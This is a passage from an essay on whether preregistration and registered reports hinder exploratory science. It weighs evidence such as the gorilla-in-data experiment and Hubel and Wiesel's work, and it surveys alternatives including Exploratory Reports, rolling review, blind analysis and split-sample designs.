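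Five of the 19 students with hypotheses found the gorilla (26%), compared with 9 of the 14 students without them (64%). Yanai and Lercher describe the students without hypotheses as almost five times more likely to find it, but their figure of 4.8 is an odds ratio. The success rate was about two and a half times as high.

The evidence from 33 students is weak (p = 0.034). Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and Quentin Gronau reanalysed the counts in Bayesian Spectacles' *Redefine Statistical Significance XIX*. They found the data about six times more probable if having a hypothesis makes students less likely to notice the gorilla than if it makes no difference. Someone who started with even odds would still see a 14% chance of no effect. The factor drops to three if the analysis allows that a hypothesis could either help or hinder. Wagenmakers and Gronau think the idea is plausible and would like to see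 a bigger experiment.

Researchers also disagree about what the test measured. According to Yanai and Lercher's follow-up, *The data-hypothesis conversation*, critics called it attentional misdirection because the design distracts people from something they would otherwise see. Yanai and Lercher answered that they had modelled it on a famous experiment in which people counting basketball passes fail to see a person in a gorilla suit. The critics, Felin, Koenderink and colleagues, replied in *Data bias* (2021) that data have no meaning until someone brings a question to them.

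The students with hypotheses had three calculations to do, none of which required a plot. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of believing in a hypothesis from the effect of having a list of tasks. That may not matter much for registered reports, because an approved protocol is also a list of tasks. One easy remedy may be to add "plot everything" to the list. In reply to Goldin-Meadow, a Center for Open Science staff member similarly suggested that journals could require some unregistered analyses in every preregistered report. He doubted that this was necessary, since psychology already rewards unexpected findings generously.

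Two of Yanai and Lercher's own projects are mildly encouraging, because the researchers had an idea in mind and still saw something else. In one, they assembled data on the evolution of *E. coli* to support a hypothesis about how bacteria expand into new niches step by step, but found that none of more than 3,000 metabolic innovations had needed more than a single transfer of genes from another organism. In the other, they collected data on embryos from five species of worm, hoping to reveal gene networks, and found a distinctive stage of development.

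### Open-ended search

Some researchers start without a prediction to test. The favourite example in neuroscience is David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's Nobel Prize-winning work on vision, which Hubel described as "by and large a huge fishing trip". In *Promoting and supporting credibility in neuroscience*, Rousselet, Hazell and colleagues (2019) cite this work to argue that journals that offer registered reports should also welcome exploratory work.

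Hubel and Wiesel recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of cats while they projected spots of light and dark. For a long time they could hardly get the cells to respond. Then one cell began firing rapidly as they slid a glass slide into the projector. It was responding to the faint moving shadow of the slide's edge, not to the spot on the slide, and it fired only when that line lay at a certain angle. They then varied the angle, and later the line's length and direction of movement, and each experiment depended on what the one before had shown.

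Hubel and Wiesel would have faced the dilemma about plans. A plan to "record from cells and try things until they fire" has no outcome measure, sample size or stopping rule, so stage 1 reviewers could hardly approve it. A detailed plan would have listed the sizes and positions of the spots but not the edge of a glass slide, so Hubel and Wiesel would have had to drop the plan when the work became interesting.

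Rozin adds that the difficulty can continue after the exploratory phase. In his experience, the first study after exploration, which seems the natural one to preregister, usually turns out to be an unintended pilot that reveals unanticipated variables and ambiguities.

Reviewers could still have asked whether the question mattered and whether the electrodes could pick up a single cell. Grant panels routinely ask such questions, and a commenter on Andrew Gelman's blog pointed out that grant review already happens before results, though it doesn't always bind the scientists afterwards. But a grant panel pays for an attempt, while a journal that grants in-principle acceptance promises to publish the paper whatever the results. Scott's worry about reputation is also most plausible here, because applicants' names are likely to count for more when the plan contains less. She gives no figures for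 this, and reviewers who see the results can be swayed by famous names too.

Gelman's own post, *Pre-results review* (2019), makes the best case for the premise about worth. Suppose a journal that decides before results receives a carefully designed study of extrasensory perception. The methods are fine but there is no theory behind them, so the journal should turn it down. Otherwise it would have to accept every well-designed test of spoon-bending and perpetual motion too. But if the researchers run the study anyway and get a clean positive result, they have made a great discovery that somebody ought to publish, so whether the study is worth publishing depends on its result.

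A little arithmetic shows why tests don't usually have this problem. Let *p* be the chance that a study succeeds, *V* the value of a success and *v* the value of a null result. Before the data are in, the most that a reviewer can judge is the expected value,

*pV* + (1 − *p*)*v*.

In a good test of a disputed theory, readers learn something whatever the result, so *V* and *v* are close together and the expected value is a fair guide to what the finished article will be worth. In a long shot they are far apart. If success has a one in a thousand chance and would be worth 1,000 ordinary papers, while a null result is worth nothing, the study's expected value is that of one ordinary paper, but the finished article will be worth either 1,000 ordinary papers or nothing. A reviewer can assess the gamble beforehand, and that may be enough for a funder, but a journal editor with limited space would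 rather know the result.

Registered reports deliberately exclude results from publication decisions. TU Delft's *Registered Reports Guidelines* tell reviewers that editors will not base decisions on the importance, novelty or clarity of the results. Under Gelman's solution, the first ESP study would have to appear in a journal that considers results. A second laboratory could then seek results-blind acceptance for a replication, using the first result as justification in place of the missing theory. This is sensible, but it concedes the critics' premise, because it works only if some journals continue to judge discoveries by their results.

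The famous examples make exploration look better than it is. Goldin-Meadow relies on Jean Piaget, who worked out how children's thinking develops partly by watching his own three infants. She thinks nobody could have preregistered his early studies. One commenter called this hindsight bias and asked how many comparable studies of three children had led to no discovery. Nobody knows, or knows how many exploratory studies in neuroscience found nothing, because journals that choose studies by their results leave out the failures. Registered reports were meant to correct this publication bias.

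Computer simulations give some support to searching without a theory. Marina Dubova, Arseny Moskvichev and Kevin Zollman built a model in which artificial scientists choose experiments, form theories from the data and learn from one another. Their world is a set of overlapping clusters of points, and each theory is a small neural network that learns to compress the observations and reconstruct them. Some agents choose experiments to confirm a theory, some to falsify one and some to settle a disagreement between two, while others choose at random. The random experimenters ended up with the best theories, as the Santa Fe Institute's *Reassessing the scientific method* explains. The theory-led agents explained the data they collected well, but those data were less representative of the simulated world.

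Dubova calls the result weird and says it is too early to give up carefully designed experiments. The result also supports critics of preregistration less than it might seem to. The agents drew their experiments from a space that the modellers had defined in advance, which already included every dimension that mattered. Hubel and Wiesel had no such predefined space. Researchers who do have one can easily preregister random sampling by stating the range of conditions and the number of draws. The simulation is evidence against requiring a hypothesis, which PCI Registered Reports doesn't do, but it provides little evidence about whether to require a plan.

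### Building models and methods

Modellers usually fit a model to the data, see where it fits poorly, change it and fit it again. Trish Van Zandt granted that preregistering experimental procedures might make some sense, but wrote that preregistering models would serve no useful purpose.

Wagenmakers and a co-author replied on Bayesian Spectacles. They accept that preregistration is less useful at the start of exploratory model building, and that the time it takes may outweigh the benefits. But they call it "hubris" to suppose that modellers are immune to the biases of other scientists. Their example is an imaginary Dr deVille, whose new model of memory explains three phenomena but fails on two others. Readers may wonder whether her next article will mention the failures. Later she finds that the model works for everyone except dog owners, so she adjusts it and reports that it predicts the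 effect only in people without dogs.

Wagenmakers, one of the critics of unplanned significance tests discussed earlier, thinks Bayesian modellers have the same problem. Suppose a dataset favours one model over its rival by a factor of ten. A modeller who first notices the model because it seems to fit, and then formally tests it on the same data, counts that factor twice and treats the evidence as a hundred to one. He and his co-author suggest, half-jokingly, that modellers might register a statement that their work is purely exploratory and that readers should ignore the statistics.

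They also describe a more practical way around the dilemma about plans. In a 2017 study, Wagenmakers and other colleagues preregistered the modeller's task, then gave the modeller a dataset in which they had shuffled the key outcome. The modeller could still examine the data and choose a suitable model, but couldn't steer towards a desired result because the shuffling had hidden it. The plan could therefore leave the choice of model to the modeller's judgment without allowing bias. Shuffling won't help someone who has to see the real pattern to know what sort of model to build.

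Developing a method, such as an algorithm or a laboratory technique, is different again, because the aim is a tool that works. A programmer may discard forty versions, and a report on each failure would be of little use. Results-blind reviewers would struggle to assess a proposal to keep trying until something works. But people can check a finished tool by using it, so they depend less on an honest history of how it was developed.

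That changes when the tool is a way of producing evidence. Another commenter on Gelman's post described a friend's doctoral research on whether small children can infer the intentions behind aggressive behaviour. Over a series of pilots, the laboratory replaced actors with puppets, changed the puppets' appearance, moved between video and live performance, rewrote the script, narrowed the age range and had the mothers leave the room. If the final version works, preregistering it will guard against p-hacking in that study but won't tell readers about the pilots. Each failed version may mean little by itself, but together they would show that the effect appears only under quite special conditions, which is important for anyone drawing a general conclusion about children.

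Machine-learning researchers have tried results-blind review for new methods. At workshops in 2020 and 2021 at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, researchers submitted proposals with no experimental results. Reviewers judged the idea and the planned experiments. Researchers whose proposals were accepted then ran the experiments and wrote them up, whether or not the method had succeeded. The format suits someone who already has a fairly definite idea and wants to test whether it beats the alternatives, but it doesn't cover the months of tinkering that often produce such ideas.

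Method developers most need results-blind review at the comparison stage. In *Pitfalls and Potentials in Simulation Studies* (2024), Pawel, Kook and Reeve invented a prediction method that they had no reason to expect would outperform existing ones. They wrote a protocol for a fair comparison and followed it, and the new method showed no real advantage. Then they broke the protocol in ways that readers of an ordinary article couldn't detect. They adjusted the simulated data to suit their method, left out a strong competitor and reported only favourable conditions. The method now looked superior. In *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options when interpreting their results* (2022), Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues tried many combinations of reasonable choices in a single benchmark, such as which datasets to include and how to average the scores. The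 same methods could rank near the top or near the bottom depending on those choices.

Suppose a new method is exactly as good as an old one, so each has a one-half chance of winning on any given dataset. If the developer names five datasets in advance, the new method has a 1 in 32 chance, or about 3%, of winning on all five. If the developer runs ten and reports the best five, the new method wins on all five reported datasets whenever it wins on at least five of the ten, which happens 62% of the time.

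Developers who find a method by trial and error can still commit in advance to the claim that it beats another method, with a stated outcome and a plan that reviewers can assess. The objection that discovery can't follow a plan applies to inventing the method, not to comparing it with another.

### Does exploration lose standing?

The premise about prestige is a prediction about how people will behave, so it needs a different kind of evidence. One of Goldin-Meadow's critics dismissed it too quickly, comparing it to the claim that a cancer treatment "marginalises" treatments for hepatitis. Treatments do compete for money, and studies compete for journal space and their authors compete for jobs. *Psychological Science* awards a badge for preregistration, which an exploratory study with no plan can't earn.

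In the Psychonomic Society's *You must tug that thread*, the psychologist Richard Morey raises a subtler version of the worry. Good scientists explore their own data for reasons to doubt the result, by trying other analyses and looking for flaws in the measurements. If a preregistered test earns trust by itself, researchers have little incentive to run checks that might undermine the paper. Supporters always say that such checks are allowed, but Morey argues that permission won't make up for a missing incentive. On this account, overselling preregistration would harm exploration inside confirmatory studies as well as outside them.

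Relatively few psychologists raise the problem unprompted. *Registered report* (Spitzer and Mueller, 2023) surveyed researchers about preregistration. Asked for drawbacks in an open text box, 13 of 182 respondents (7.14%) named a perceived devaluation of exploratory research. Time was the most common complaint, at 43%. Asked what long-term harm mandatory preregistration might do, 32 of 241 respondents (13.28%) mentioned discouragement of exploratory research.

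People answer open questions with what comes to mind first, so more respondents would probably have agreed with the worry if Spitzer and Mueller had asked about it directly. The sample was also favorable to preregistration. Even among respondents recruited outside a preregistration registry, about 62% had preregistered a study, while an earlier check of 188 psychology articles from 2014 to 2017 found a preregistration statement in only 3%. People whose work doesn't suit preregistration may have been less inclined to take a survey about it.

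Spitzer and Mueller also found that 54% of 94 researchers who had never preregistered worried about low flexibility, while 15% of 190 who had preregistered said that a lack of flexibility during their analyses had been a problem. The fear may well be exaggerated, but the two groups are different people, and those who expected trouble may have sensibly avoided preregistration.

Registered reports don't seem to be duller than other papers. Courtney Soderberg, Tim Errington and colleagues recruited 353 researchers to evaluate 29 published registered reports and 57 comparison articles, half of them by the same lead authors and half on similar topics from the same journals. Each reviewer read one article of each kind, in random order, and rated them on 19 criteria, some before reading the results, some after, and a few after then seeing the title and abstract. The Center for Open Science's *Initial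 evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021) reports that registered reports had the higher average on all 19. The differences were substantial for the rigour of the methods and analysis but slight for the novelty of the question, where the range of uncertainty included a small advantage for ordinary articles. Ellis sums this up as no difference in novelty or creativity.

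This is decent evidence that writing a plan doesn't make a study less original. However, the comparison was observational, as Errington stressed, and authors had chosen which format to use. It also can't measure the loss that critics fear most, because if registered reports led a researcher to give up on an exploratory study, there would be no article for the reviewers to rate. To detect that loss, someone would have to track how much exploratory work journals publish, and how hiring committees treat it, as preregistration spreads. For now, the premise about prestige is plausible but unproven.

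Supporters of Registered Reports have become more careful about what they claim for the format. In 2013 Scott complained that Chambers was promising studies with "a substantially higher truth value" than regular ones. In *The past, present and future of Registered Reports*, Chambers and Tzavella (2022) acknowledged that the format is not a universal solution.

### Which premises survive

Leaving prestige aside, the other four premises fare quite differently depending on the kind of discovery:

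| Premise | Chance discovery | Open-ended search | Method development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers have only a question, a prediction and a plan | True but harmless, because there is a planned study to judge | True, and often too little to go on | A problem for inventing the tool, not for comparing it with others |
| Each step depends on the last | Only after the find | True | True until the tool works |
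| Plans are too vague or too elaborate | False for the original study | True unless researchers can list the conditions in advance | False for comparisons; shuffled data can help modellers |
| Nobody can judge the worth beforehand | True, but the article is already accepted | True, especially for long shots | Partly true, though users can test the finished tool |

The argument therefore supports a narrower conclusion than Scott intended. It is a good reason not to require in-principle acceptance for open-ended searches or for the trial and error of building a new tool. But it doesn't justify keeping chance findings out of registered reports, or letting developers choose their benchmarks after seeing the scores. It is also a weak objection to plain preregistration, which at worst takes an explorer some time and produces a document of little use.

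Critics and supporters disagree less than the tone of the debate suggests. Goldin-Meadow herself decided that preregistration needn't stifle discovery, and Lindsay agreed that reviewers can't do much with an exploratory proposal. They leave open how a journal should treat an exploratory study once the results are in. Editors have to see the findings to know whether they are worth publishing, which gives authors the old incentive to present a chance pattern as a discovery.

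## Publishing formats made for exploratory work

Authors have less reason to disguise exploration as a test if a journal will publish it as exploration. The neuropsychology journal *Cortex* created an article type for exploratory studies in 2017 for this reason. Researchers have also proposed continuously updated research logs, registrations that grow with a project, shorter registration forms and public archives. These formats differ in what researchers commit to in advance, who judges the work and when, whether acceptance depends on the results, and what researchers could still hide.

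### Exploratory Reports

*Cortex* was among the first journals to offer registered reports. Its editors found that the format worked best for replications and mature questions, where earlier studies support precise predictions. In *Exploratory reports*, McIntosh (2017) wrote that researchers could in principle preregister an exploratory study, but the plan might be "self-defeatingly complex and restrictive in practice". He shared the critics' worry that badges for preregistration would lower the standing of other work. He wanted a high-status format in which authors could admit they had been exploring.

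Researchers submit an Exploratory Report after finishing the study, without having committed to anything in advance, and editors and reviewers see the results when they judge it. McIntosh promised that standards would be as high as ever, but that reviewers would weigh a paper's strengths according to what its authors claimed. If the results are provisional, the discussion has to be outstanding and generate new predictions that others can test. If the authors draw a firm conclusion, the evidence has to be more compelling than usual, because anyone who searches a large dataset is likely to find some shallow patterns.

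A small p-value isn't enough to make evidence compelling. McIntosh thought significance testing was arguably meaningless in exploratory work, and he welcomed papers without p-values. He wanted authors to plot their data as fully as possible and estimate effect sizes, which helps other researchers plan a follow-up. Under Cortex's *Exploratory Reports Guidelines* (2021), authors may report confidence intervals but shouldn't use them in place of significance tests. This is an easy mistake to make, because a 95% interval that excludes zero usually corresponds to a p-value below 0.05.

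The 2021 guidelines also widened the format from open-ended studies to any groundwork for later hypothesis tests. Authors can now submit an agreed definition of a concept, a comparison of ways to process brain data, or a study of how well a task measures what it is meant to measure. They can therefore use the format to publish much of the method development that fits badly into registered reports. McIntosh did not want authors to use it to salvage weak experiments, or to publish pilot studies that they ought to follow up themselves.

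Authors must upload their data when they submit. The 2021 guidelines also require the analysis code, and allow exceptions only in rare cases where law or ethics prevents sharing. McIntosh directed anyone unwilling to share to a different article type. Reviewers can use the data to try other reasonable analyses and see whether a finding disappears.

However, reviewers can only check what authors upload. Suppose a team measures 21 variables, which make 210 possible pairs, and reports the strongest correlation. A reviewer who receives all 21 columns can count the pairs and discount the result accordingly, but one who receives only the two correlated columns cannot. The team would still meet the requirement to provide enough data to reproduce the reported analyses, although *Cortex* also asks authors to present their data fully. Authors can also leave out whole experiments that found nothing.

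Acceptance depends on the results, but more for some submissions than for others. A database of clinical records from patients with a rare condition, which McIntosh gave as an example of a suitable submission, is valuable whatever patterns it contains. A search for patterns in ordinary data, however, has to find something interesting. Researchers no longer need to pretend that they predicted the pattern, but they still benefit from making it look important.

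It is unclear how popular the format has been, because no published count of Exploratory Reports is easy to find. The University of Edinburgh's *Cortex (Journal)* page lists McIntosh as the journal's Exploratory Reports editor from 2017 to 2024. In their 2022 review, Chambers and Tzavella pointed to formats for exploratory work at only three journals: *Cortex*, the *International Review of Social Psychology* and *BMJ Open Science*. By then, about 300 journals offered registered reports. A count of Exploratory Reports would understate how much exploratory work *Cortex* publishes, because authors may also submit such work as an ordinary article. McIntosh cited the journal's first five research reports of 2017 as examples.

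### A starting plan and a running log

Ulrich Dirnagl, a biomedical researcher in Berlin, wanted to keep some of the benefits of advance review. His *Preregistration of exploratory research* (2020) compares laboratory scientists to explorers such as Magellan, who told the monarchs funding their voyages where they meant to go, then mapped where they actually went. A laboratory could likewise register its main question or suspected mechanism, with tentative rules for experiments and analyses. It would then keep a log alongside the plan, and add to the log whenever new data came in or the team decided what to do next.

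Suppose a team registers a plan to find out how a drug protects brain cells from lack of oxygen, and starts with one suspected protein. That protein turns out not to matter, but an odd reading in a control dish points to another. An ordinary article might present the second protein as the original idea. With a log, readers could see the failed first idea, the odd reading and the date the team changed course. Dirnagl complains that articles in top journals are full of paragraphs that begin "Next we", as if each experiment had followed logically from the last. He thinks a log would produce a truthful version of this story.

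Reviewers could read the log as the work proceeds. Dirnagl calls this "rolling review", a term he takes from Chambers and Tzavella. Reviewers could also criticise the starting plan before the laboratory spends money or uses animals. Dirnagl suggests that the starting plan could serve as stage 1 of a registered report, but he doesn't explain what the journal's promise to publish would cover once the team abandoned the plan.

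Chambers and Tzavella describe one way to fill this gap. Authors would set up an online workspace for their protocols, code and data, and reviewers would join as observers. The reviewers would approve each update to the protocol, and the journal would extend its in-principle acceptance to cover the new step. The proposal is meant for fields such as virology and chemical biology, where one experiment often leads to the next within days. Ordinary stage 1 review is too slow for this because it typically delays the start of research by several months.

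Under rolling acceptance, reviewers would approve each experiment before seeing its results but after seeing the results of earlier ones. They may be more willing to promise publication of a fourth experiment if the first three had exciting results. The journal could reduce this problem by promising at the outset to publish whatever the team had completed when it stopped.

Dirnagl admits that researchers could cheat by logging experiments selectively. He replies that they would lose the chance to get useful advice before starting, but a team could submit an honest plan, take the advice, and then leave failed experiments out of the log. He also hopes that keeping a log will make researchers more aware of the limits of exploratory work, which may well be true of careless researchers but not of those determined to cheat. A log is most convincing when the researchers don't control what goes into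 it, for instance because the laboratory's instruments record every run. The same applies to AI research agents.

There seems to be no count of studies that have used a plan and log in this way, and Chambers and Tzavella present rolling acceptance as a future possibility. Waldron and Allen (2022), in *Not all pre-registrations are equal*, report without giving figures that a related practice is growing, in which researchers register each stage of a project as they reach it.

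### Adding studies to a registered report

PCI Registered Reports already runs a formal version of this staged approach, called incremental registration. Authors may include unplanned analyses in a stage 2 manuscript, but not unplanned studies. If their first study produces a major surprise, they can ask for approval to add a follow-up study to the same article, and the editor tries to speed up the review. If reviewers reject the addition, the authors can still have the approved version recommended.

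PCI Registered Reports treats the follow-up like any other registered report, so authors need a detailed plan, and acceptance doesn't depend on what they find. This works well for chance discoveries, but it wouldn't have helped Hubel and Wiesel, who would have needed a new approval every time a cell responded in an interesting way.

For large projects, authors can also submit one long plan at stage 1 and publish several articles from it. This option isn't suited to exploration, because authors must specify each study in the usual detail and decide beforehand which parts will become separate articles.

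Authors who want to measure something without predicting the result have an easier time. In place of a test, they can plan to collect enough data for an estimate of a given precision. For example, suppose a team wants to know what proportion of patients with some condition lose their sense of smell. The 95% margin of error is at most about

1.96 × √(0.25/n),

where n is the number of patients, so 385 patients would be enough for a margin of five percentage points. Reviewers can judge this plan without a hypothesis. Chambers and Tzavella give the example of a marine biologist who measures fish, plankton and organic matter to assess the health of an ecosystem. The biologist predicts nothing, but says beforehand which readings would lead to which conclusion. They also say that almost all registered reports do test hypotheses.

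Many explorers work with data that someone has already collected. PCI Registered Reports accepts such studies, and grades every submission by how much the authors could already know:

- **Level 6:** the data don't exist yet.
- **Level 5:** the data exist, but the authors can prove that they haven't had access.
- **Level 4:** the authors can't prove this, but certify it.
- **Level 3:** the authors have access, but certify that they haven't looked.
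- **Level 2:** the authors have looked at some of the data, but not at the key variables.
- **Level 1:** the authors have seen the key variables, but haven't run the planned analyses on them.

Authors at levels 1 and 2 usually have to take further precautions, such as a stricter significance threshold, a multiverse analysis or an analyst who works on masked data. Authors who already know the results of the planned analyses can't apply. The level appears beside the abstract of the finished article, so readers can take it into account. Some journals that accept the platform's recommendations require a higher level than the platform does.

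From level 4 down, the grades depend on trusting what authors report. Chambers and Tzavella argue that registering a study after doing it would be fraud, and would fail anyway because reviewers usually ask for at least minor changes to the design. This argument is strong when authors claim that they haven't collected any data. It is weaker for existing data, because the design is already settled and reviewers can only ask for changes to the analysis. An author who has already found a pattern in the dataset could agree to most of those changes and still find the same pattern.

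Authors can also leave pilot studies out of their submission. The platform publishes the pilots they include, but it has no obvious way to learn of the others. The platform makes it hard to hide a study after acceptance. If authors withdraw, it publishes their protocol and the reason. If they miss the agreed deadline by six months and stop answering messages, it treats the study as withdrawn.

The *List of PCI RR-friendly journals* includes 35 journals that accept recommendations from PCI Registered Reports. Chambers and Tzavella counted 591 completed registered reports in 94 outlets across all publishers, but they don't report how many had no hypothesis or added a study partway through. They say that registered reports aren't designed to make purely exploratory science more robust or transparent.

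### Shorter forms for laboratory work

Researchers can also register a plan without involving a journal. In *A call for preregistration of in vitro research* (April 2026), Heinl, Franco and colleagues proposed this for experiments on cells and tissues outside a living body. They want such methods to replace more animal experiments, but that requires reliable results. When a large project repeated published cancer studies, only 54% of its in vitro experiments showed an effect similar to the original.

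Heinl and colleagues want researchers to register both confirmatory and exploratory studies. A confirmatory study would need full hypotheses and an analysis plan. For an exploratory study, researchers would fill in a shorter form with the essentials they can predict, including the reason for the study, the planned methods and analysis, and the criteria for decisions made during the study. They could change the entry at any time, and the registry would record each change. They could also keep the plan private for a while so that competitors couldn't copy it.

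Even a short registration form can give readers useful information. Suppose a laboratory screens 5,000 compounds and follows up any whose response exceeds a threshold that an inert compound would pass 1% of the time. If every compound is inert, about 50 will pass by chance. If the laboratory registers the threshold in advance, readers who see 60 candidates will know that most could be false leads. That is harder to work out if the laboratory picks the threshold after seeing the responses.

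Nobody would review the plan when the laboratory registers it, and no journal would have promised to publish the study. Heinl and colleagues would like journal reviewers to compare the plan with the finished article. They recognise that reviewers are already overburdened, so they suggest giving them checklists and AI tools, or just requiring authors to link to the plan.

Short forms also leave authors a lot of freedom. Waldron and Allen surveyed 300 preregistrations, which ranged from bare notes on a hypothesis to complete protocols. They worry that a minimal plan lets researchers keep the flexibility of exploration while gaining the credibility of a test. In *Science*, for example, they found articles under a "hypothesis" heading that linked to preregistrations peer reviewers had not formally assessed. In *Pre-registration and Registered Reports in Ecology and Evolutionary Biology*, Pick,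 Takola and colleagues cite a study in which preregistration prevented p-hacking only when it included a specific analysis plan.

A short exploratory form therefore probably won't do much to stop p-hacking. Its main use is to label the study as exploratory before the results are in, which makes it harder for researchers to call it a test later. Heinl and colleagues would have researchers register exploratory studies after the pilot experiments, so the label wouldn't cover the pilots, where most of the exploring in a laboratory may happen. They also suggest that employers and funders could count preregistrations as a sign of good practice. This might backfire with short forms, since researchers could produce many of them with little effort.

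The shorter templates don't exist yet, and no open registry is dedicated to in vitro studies. The record in animal research isn't encouraging. Its two dedicated registries held a total of 536 protocols on 19 January 2026, about seven years after such registration began, and Waldron and Allen's survey found no animal studies. Pick and colleagues mention an informal survey in which fewer than 1% of ecology and evolution studies from 2023 had a preregistration. In psychology, the figure for 2022 was between 7% and 16%.

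### Open exploration

*Open exploration*, an *eLife* article by Thompson, Wright and Bissett, suggests two ways to report exploratory work that require no advance plan. First, articles could have separate methods and results sections for exploration, where authors describe their pilot studies, their early hypotheses that turned out to be wrong, and how they arrived at the hypothesis they eventually tested. Second, researchers could put their other explorations, successful or not, in public repositories, ideally with data and code, so that other people can cite them.

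They see exploration as a skill that young scientists can't easily learn while everyone hides their exploration. A psychologist might try twenty versions of a task before one works, but a student who reads the article sees only the last version. With enough repositories, other researchers could also map which settings people had and hadn't tried.

*eLife* published the peer reviews with the article, and two of the three reviewers were unenthusiastic. One, a biologist, thought separate sections would stigmatise exploration. This objection also applies to Exploratory Reports, and nobody seems to have tested it. The same reviewer doubted that biologists feel much pressure to present their work as confirmation, since journals in the field select mostly for novelty. Another reviewer, who liked the article better, pointed out that many authors already label their unplanned results and use repositories.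 Thompson and colleagues accept that their proposals aren't necessarily new.

Interpreting a failure in a repository is a harder problem. The first reviewer worried that readers couldn't tell a real dead end from a badly run experiment, and might give up on a good idea. Thompson and colleagues reply that telling them apart may become easier as more people share their work. If a typical small study has an even chance of detecting a real effect, one failure is weak evidence against the effect, but five independent failures would happen only about 3% of the time if the effect were real. More failures don't help if all five laboratories used the same faulty method, though shared protocols would let someone notice the fault.

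The two suggestions differ in whether anyone reviews the findings. Reviewers judge articles in the separate sections as usual, with the results in view. Nobody reviews the findings in repositories, so researchers can upload dead ends as readily as successes, but readers can't treat an upload as a sign of quality. In both cases, researchers can leave out whatever they like. As with most of these formats, there is no obvious count of how many researchers have taken up the idea.

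### Blind analysis

In a blind analysis, researchers choose how to analyse their data while something conceals the answer. Chambers and Tzavella recommend it to authors who can't specify every step of an analysis in advance. The 2017 modelling study described earlier, which Gilles Dutilh led with Wagenmakers as a co-author, worked like this. In outline:

1. The researchers register the question and the way they will mask the data.
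2. Someone other than the analyst shuffles the outcome, so that each participant's score now belongs to a random other participant.
3. The analyst explores the shuffled data, deals with outliers and missing values, and settles on an analysis.
4. The analyst records the choice, and only then runs the analysis on the real data.

Choosing the analysis on shuffled data protects the test's 5% false-positive rate. In Gelman and Loken's notation, that guarantee fails when the analysis choices φ depend on the data y. Here they depend on a shuffled copy, y*, so the test statistic is T(y; φ(y*)). If the outcome is unrelated to whatever the researchers are studying, the true pairing of people and scores is another random shuffle, and the analyst can't learn anything about it from y*.

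Suppose an analyst is choosing among ten analyses, which for simplicity are independent. If there is no real effect, trying all ten on the real data and keeping the best result gives a 40% chance of a false positive. Trying all ten on the shuffled data and running only the favourite on the real data lowers that chance to 5%.

If masking hides which group received the treatment but not how far apart the groups are, an analyst can still choose the analysis that makes the gap widest. PCI Registered Reports therefore requires authors to describe the masking in enough detail for others to reproduce it, and reviewers must be satisfied that it is robust. If they approve, authors get the usual promise of publication whatever the result. An analyst could still look at the real data early, which is difficult to detect unless someone else holds the data.

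Blind analysis doesn't help anyone discover an unexpected relationship. In Yanai and Lercher's made-up dataset, the gorilla appears only in a plot of each person's steps against their body mass index, so shuffling the steps would erase it. An analyst might notice it after unmasking the data, but it would then be an unplanned finding like any other.

Chambers and Tzavella cite one registered report that used the method, by Dutilh and colleagues. How many others there have been is unclear.

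### Freedom to explore and a promise to publish

| Format | Commitment in advance | Who judges, and when | Is acceptance independent of results? | What authors can still hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory Reports | None | Reviewers, after the results | No | Unreported data, analyses and experiments |
| Starting plan and log | A question and tentative rules | Reviewers, as the work proceeds | One step at a time, if the journal offers rolling acceptance | Experiments missing from the log |
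| Incremental registration | A full plan for each study | Reviewers, before and after each study | Yes | Pilot studies and earlier looks at existing data |
| Short laboratory forms (proposed) | An outline of methods and analysis | Journal reviewers, after the results | No | Pilot studies, and choices that a vague plan leaves open |
| Exploratory sections in articles | None | Reviewers, after the results | No | Anything the authors leave out |
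| Public repositories | None | Nobody | Yes, because nobody selects | Anything the authors don't upload |
| Blind analysis in a registered report | The question, data collection and masking | Reviewers, before the unmasking and after | Yes | An early look at the real data |

Formats that give researchers more freedom to explore generally make acceptance depend more on what they find. Reviewers can only promise to publish what they can assess beforehand, and they can assess very little when the researcher is free to change the question, the measurements and the analysis. Incremental registration keeps each new study's result from affecting its acceptance, but only because the authors first write a plan for the study.

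Repositories and blind analysis are only apparent exceptions. Repositories accept everything, so an upload earns little credit. Blind analysis combines real freedom with a promise to publish, but the freedom covers only the analysis. Researchers still have to know their question and which data will answer it.

The promise is valuable to authors. Chambers and Tzavella report that *Cortex* rejects about 10% of registered reports at stage 1 and none at stage 2, compared with about 90% of ordinary articles. Some of this gap may come from differences in who submits and what they submit. Chambers and Tzavella give no rate for Exploratory Reports, but authors who choose that format must finish the work before they learn whether it will be accepted. They can be honest about how they found a pattern, but reviewers still have to find it interesting.

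## Exploring in one sample and confirming in another

A pattern found by exploring is much more convincing if it appears again in data that weren't used to find it. Dirnagl complains that many biomedical articles claim to discover an effect and confirm it in the same experiment. Researchers with a single dataset can avoid this by making part of it inaccessible before they look at the rest.

### How to split a dataset

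Fafchamps and Labonne (2017), in *Using Split Samples to Improve Inference on Causal Effects*, describe a version for political scientists that goes roughly like this:

1. The researchers assemble their data, and an independent third party divides them in two at random. It sends one part to the researchers and keeps the other.
2. The researchers search their part however they like, and take suggestions from colleagues and referees.
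3. They choose the candidate findings they want to test and write down the exact test for each.
4. The journal decides whether to accept the article.
5. The third party releases the held-back data. The researchers run the chosen tests once, without changes, and publish the results.

The third party scrambles identification numbers so that nobody can work out how it split the data. If the data come in clusters, such as pupils within schools, it has to put all of each cluster in the same part. Pupils at one school tend to resemble each other, so dividing them would leave the two parts less independent than they look.

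In the fourth step, the editor can see the pattern and judge whether it is interesting, but has to commit before anyone knows whether it will hold up. Exploratory Reports can't offer explorers this. Acceptance still depends on what the researchers found in the first part. Fafchamps and Labonne suggest that if an editor insists on seeing the final results, the researchers should register their plan before they open the held-back data, so that they can show the registered plan to the next journal.

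In Gelman and Loken's notation, the analysis choices φ now depend only on the first part of the data, y₁, and the test uses only the second, y₂, so the test statistic is T(y₂; φ(y₁)). Because the two parts are independent, the researchers would have run the same test whatever y₂ had looked like, and the 5% guarantee holds. It holds however many times they looked at y₁ before settling on φ, so they need to count only the tests they run on y₂. A reckless search will produce more false candidates, but each still has to pass a fair test on y₂. The guarantee no longer applies if they revise a candidate after seeing y₂ and test it on y₂ again, because φ then depends on y₂.

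Written plans often leave the number of final tests unclear. Bakker, Veldkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations*, had pairs of coders read 106 registered plans and count the hypotheses in each. The two coders agreed only 14% of the time, and agreement was no better for plans written on a detailed form with 26 questions than for those written on a nearly blank one. Without a clear count, readers can't tell how strict the correction for multiple tests should be.

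### What splitting costs

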